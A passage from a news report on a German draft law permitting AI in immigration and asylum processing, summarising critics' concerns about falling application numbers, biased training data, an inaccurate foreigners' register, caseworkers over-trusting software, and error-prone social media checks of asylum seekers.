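Welfens and colleagues accept that the staff shortages and delays are real, but they doubt that applications are always rising. First-time asylum requests fell from 330,000 in 2023 to roughly 130,000 in 2025. This drop weakens the government's argument but doesn't refute it, because the law would also cover visas and residence permits. They also criticise the draft for ignoring the cost of introducing AI and alternatives such as more staff or simpler rules.

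The refugee organisation Pro Asyl warns that AI trained on past decisions could repeat the prejudices in them. The German Association for Data Protection points out that the central register of foreign nationals is known to be inaccurate, and that the AI would probably learn from much the same data. The association wants compulsory independent audits. Critics also say the draft does not explain how it would stop caseworkers from simply trusting the computer, the same problem Penner saw in systems that only make recommendations.

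The social media checks are especially risky for asylum seekers. Many have few documents, so their own testimony may be their most important evidence. If the software confuses an applicant with someone of the same name, or finds an old post with a wrong date, it could make honest testimony look false. The draft allows a check only when there is already some doubt, which is a real safeguard, but it leaves many technical details open. In early September 2026, it was still unclear when the two houses of parliament would consider the draft.
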